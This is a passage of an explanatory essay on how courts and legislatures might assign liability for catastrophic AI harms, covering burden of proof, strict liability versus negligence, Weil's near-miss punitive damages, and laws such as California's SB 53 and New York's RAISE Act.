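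The burden of proof determines who wins when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. If the judge excluded all three experts, the developer would normally win, but it would lose if the burden were reversed. Reversing the burden is fair if the missing evidence would have come from a test the developer could have run. It is harder to justify for the total risk, which nobody can measure. A developer that must disprove something unmeasurable will nearly always lose, so the court would be holding it liable without fault while still calling it negligent.

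European law has a narrower version that avoids some of this unfairness. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. If a company fails to hand over evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. A similar rule in the example case would pressure a developer to let a neutral panel test its system.

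Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), proposes another limited change. Courts already let some plaintiffs rely on a product's malfunction without identifying the exact defect, and he would extend this to negligence claims about AI. If a model did something closely analogous to a serious crime, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, plaintiffs could take their case to a jury without any other evidence of breach.

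This would let the victims' case continue if the judge excluded C. But the jury could still find for the developer, and it would have no better way to weigh the remaining figures. Bad behavior by a model is also weak evidence of carelessness if D is right that the testing would hardly have helped.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability the developer pays even if it took reasonable care, so the court doesn't have to decide whether the precaution was worth its cost. Causation is also easier to prove, because victims need to show only that the system caused their loss, not that the missing precaution would have prevented it.

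Weil argues that this gives companies better incentives than a negligence rule that courts sometimes misapply. He imagines a $900 precaution that would reduce the risk of a $100,000 injury by 1 percentage point, saving an expected $1,000. Under a negligence rule, a self-interested company will buy the precaution only if it thinks a court is more than 90 percent likely to find it negligent for going without. If the company has to pay for the injury in any case, it will buy the precaution because $900 is less than $1,000.

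The disputed probability still affects what the developer does. If its managers believe A, they expect the $50 million precaution to save $100,000, and they will skip it under either rule. Strict liability also cannot make a company pay more than it has. A developer with $4 billion of assets that believed C would expect the precaution to save it only $40 million, so it would rather skip the precaution and risk bankruptcy.

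Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophes that almost happened, because the damages from an actual catastrophe could be too large to collect. When a system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, the jury would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. In the AXRP interview, he gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 100 deaths from the first risk and 8,000 from the second. If the jury instead used the estimate of an expert who thought extinction was ten times as likely, the total would rise almost tenfold.

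Weil expects the two sides' experts to disagree about such figures, and says juries don't have to get each one right as long as they aren't biased in one direction. If juries set damages too high as often as too low, and by similar amounts, a developer still expects to pay about the right sum. This reasoning works less well for negligence, where a small error can switch the award between nothing and the full loss. Nobody knows, though, whether juries would be unbiased about extinction. Punitive damages also currently require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to ordinary damages.

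A judge would first have to decide whether strict liability applies. Under the Third Restatement, it covers an activity that creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even with reasonable care, provided the activity isn't in common use. A and C could testify about whether the risk was highly significant. A legislature could avoid that dispute by naming the kinds of AI system that strict liability covers.

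Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it takes account of benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. If a system helps cure diseases, the developer will collect only part of that value, so strict liability for every harm could keep a valuable system off the market.

He also worries about relying on any liability after the event. Developers are best placed to discover new dangers, but the prospect of a lawsuit discourages them from looking for them or telling anyone what they find. He calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse," and wants the government or neutral experts to check developers' safety work before anything goes wrong. Strict liability might reduce this problem slightly, because a developer's knowledge would no longer help to prove breach, but the developer's records could still support a claim for punitive damages.

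Weil accepts that some safety rules would help, provided they don't replace lawsuits. He favors liability mainly because it doesn't require a government to know which precautions work. That is an advantage while experts disagree, but it depends on developers wanting to find out which ones do.

### What state laws specify

A legislature could set the threshold in advance, as the nuclear commissioners did when they chose 1 in a million a year for Skull Valley. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models and took effect in January 2026, sets no probability threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks, including their use of outside assessors, but the law doesn't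 specify how much weight a court should give an assessor's opinion.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm." A court applying those words would have faced the same question as in a negligence case. The governor negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's, and it takes effect in January 2027.

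Under SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, private organizations approved by the state would certify AI models, and certified developers would get some protection in injury suits. A court could then ask whether the developer had a valid certificate instead of choosing between A, B and C. The certifier would have to make that choice before the model's release, and it might be lenient if developers could switch to a rival certifier.

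A legislature could most simply keep the probability out of court by requiring a particular precaution. As Weil explains in the AXRP interview, breaking a legal safety requirement can count as negligence in itself, while ignoring official guidelines is only evidence of it. If a statute had required the extra round of testing, the victims wouldn't need C to prove breach. But the legislators would have to know that the testing was worth requiring, and they would have heard from the same experts, who disagree about the probability.

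The plans that developers publish under SB 53 could help plaintiffs in a similar way. If the developer had promised to run the tests it left out, a jury could treat the broken promise as evidence of carelessness without estimating any probability, though developers can avoid this by promising less.
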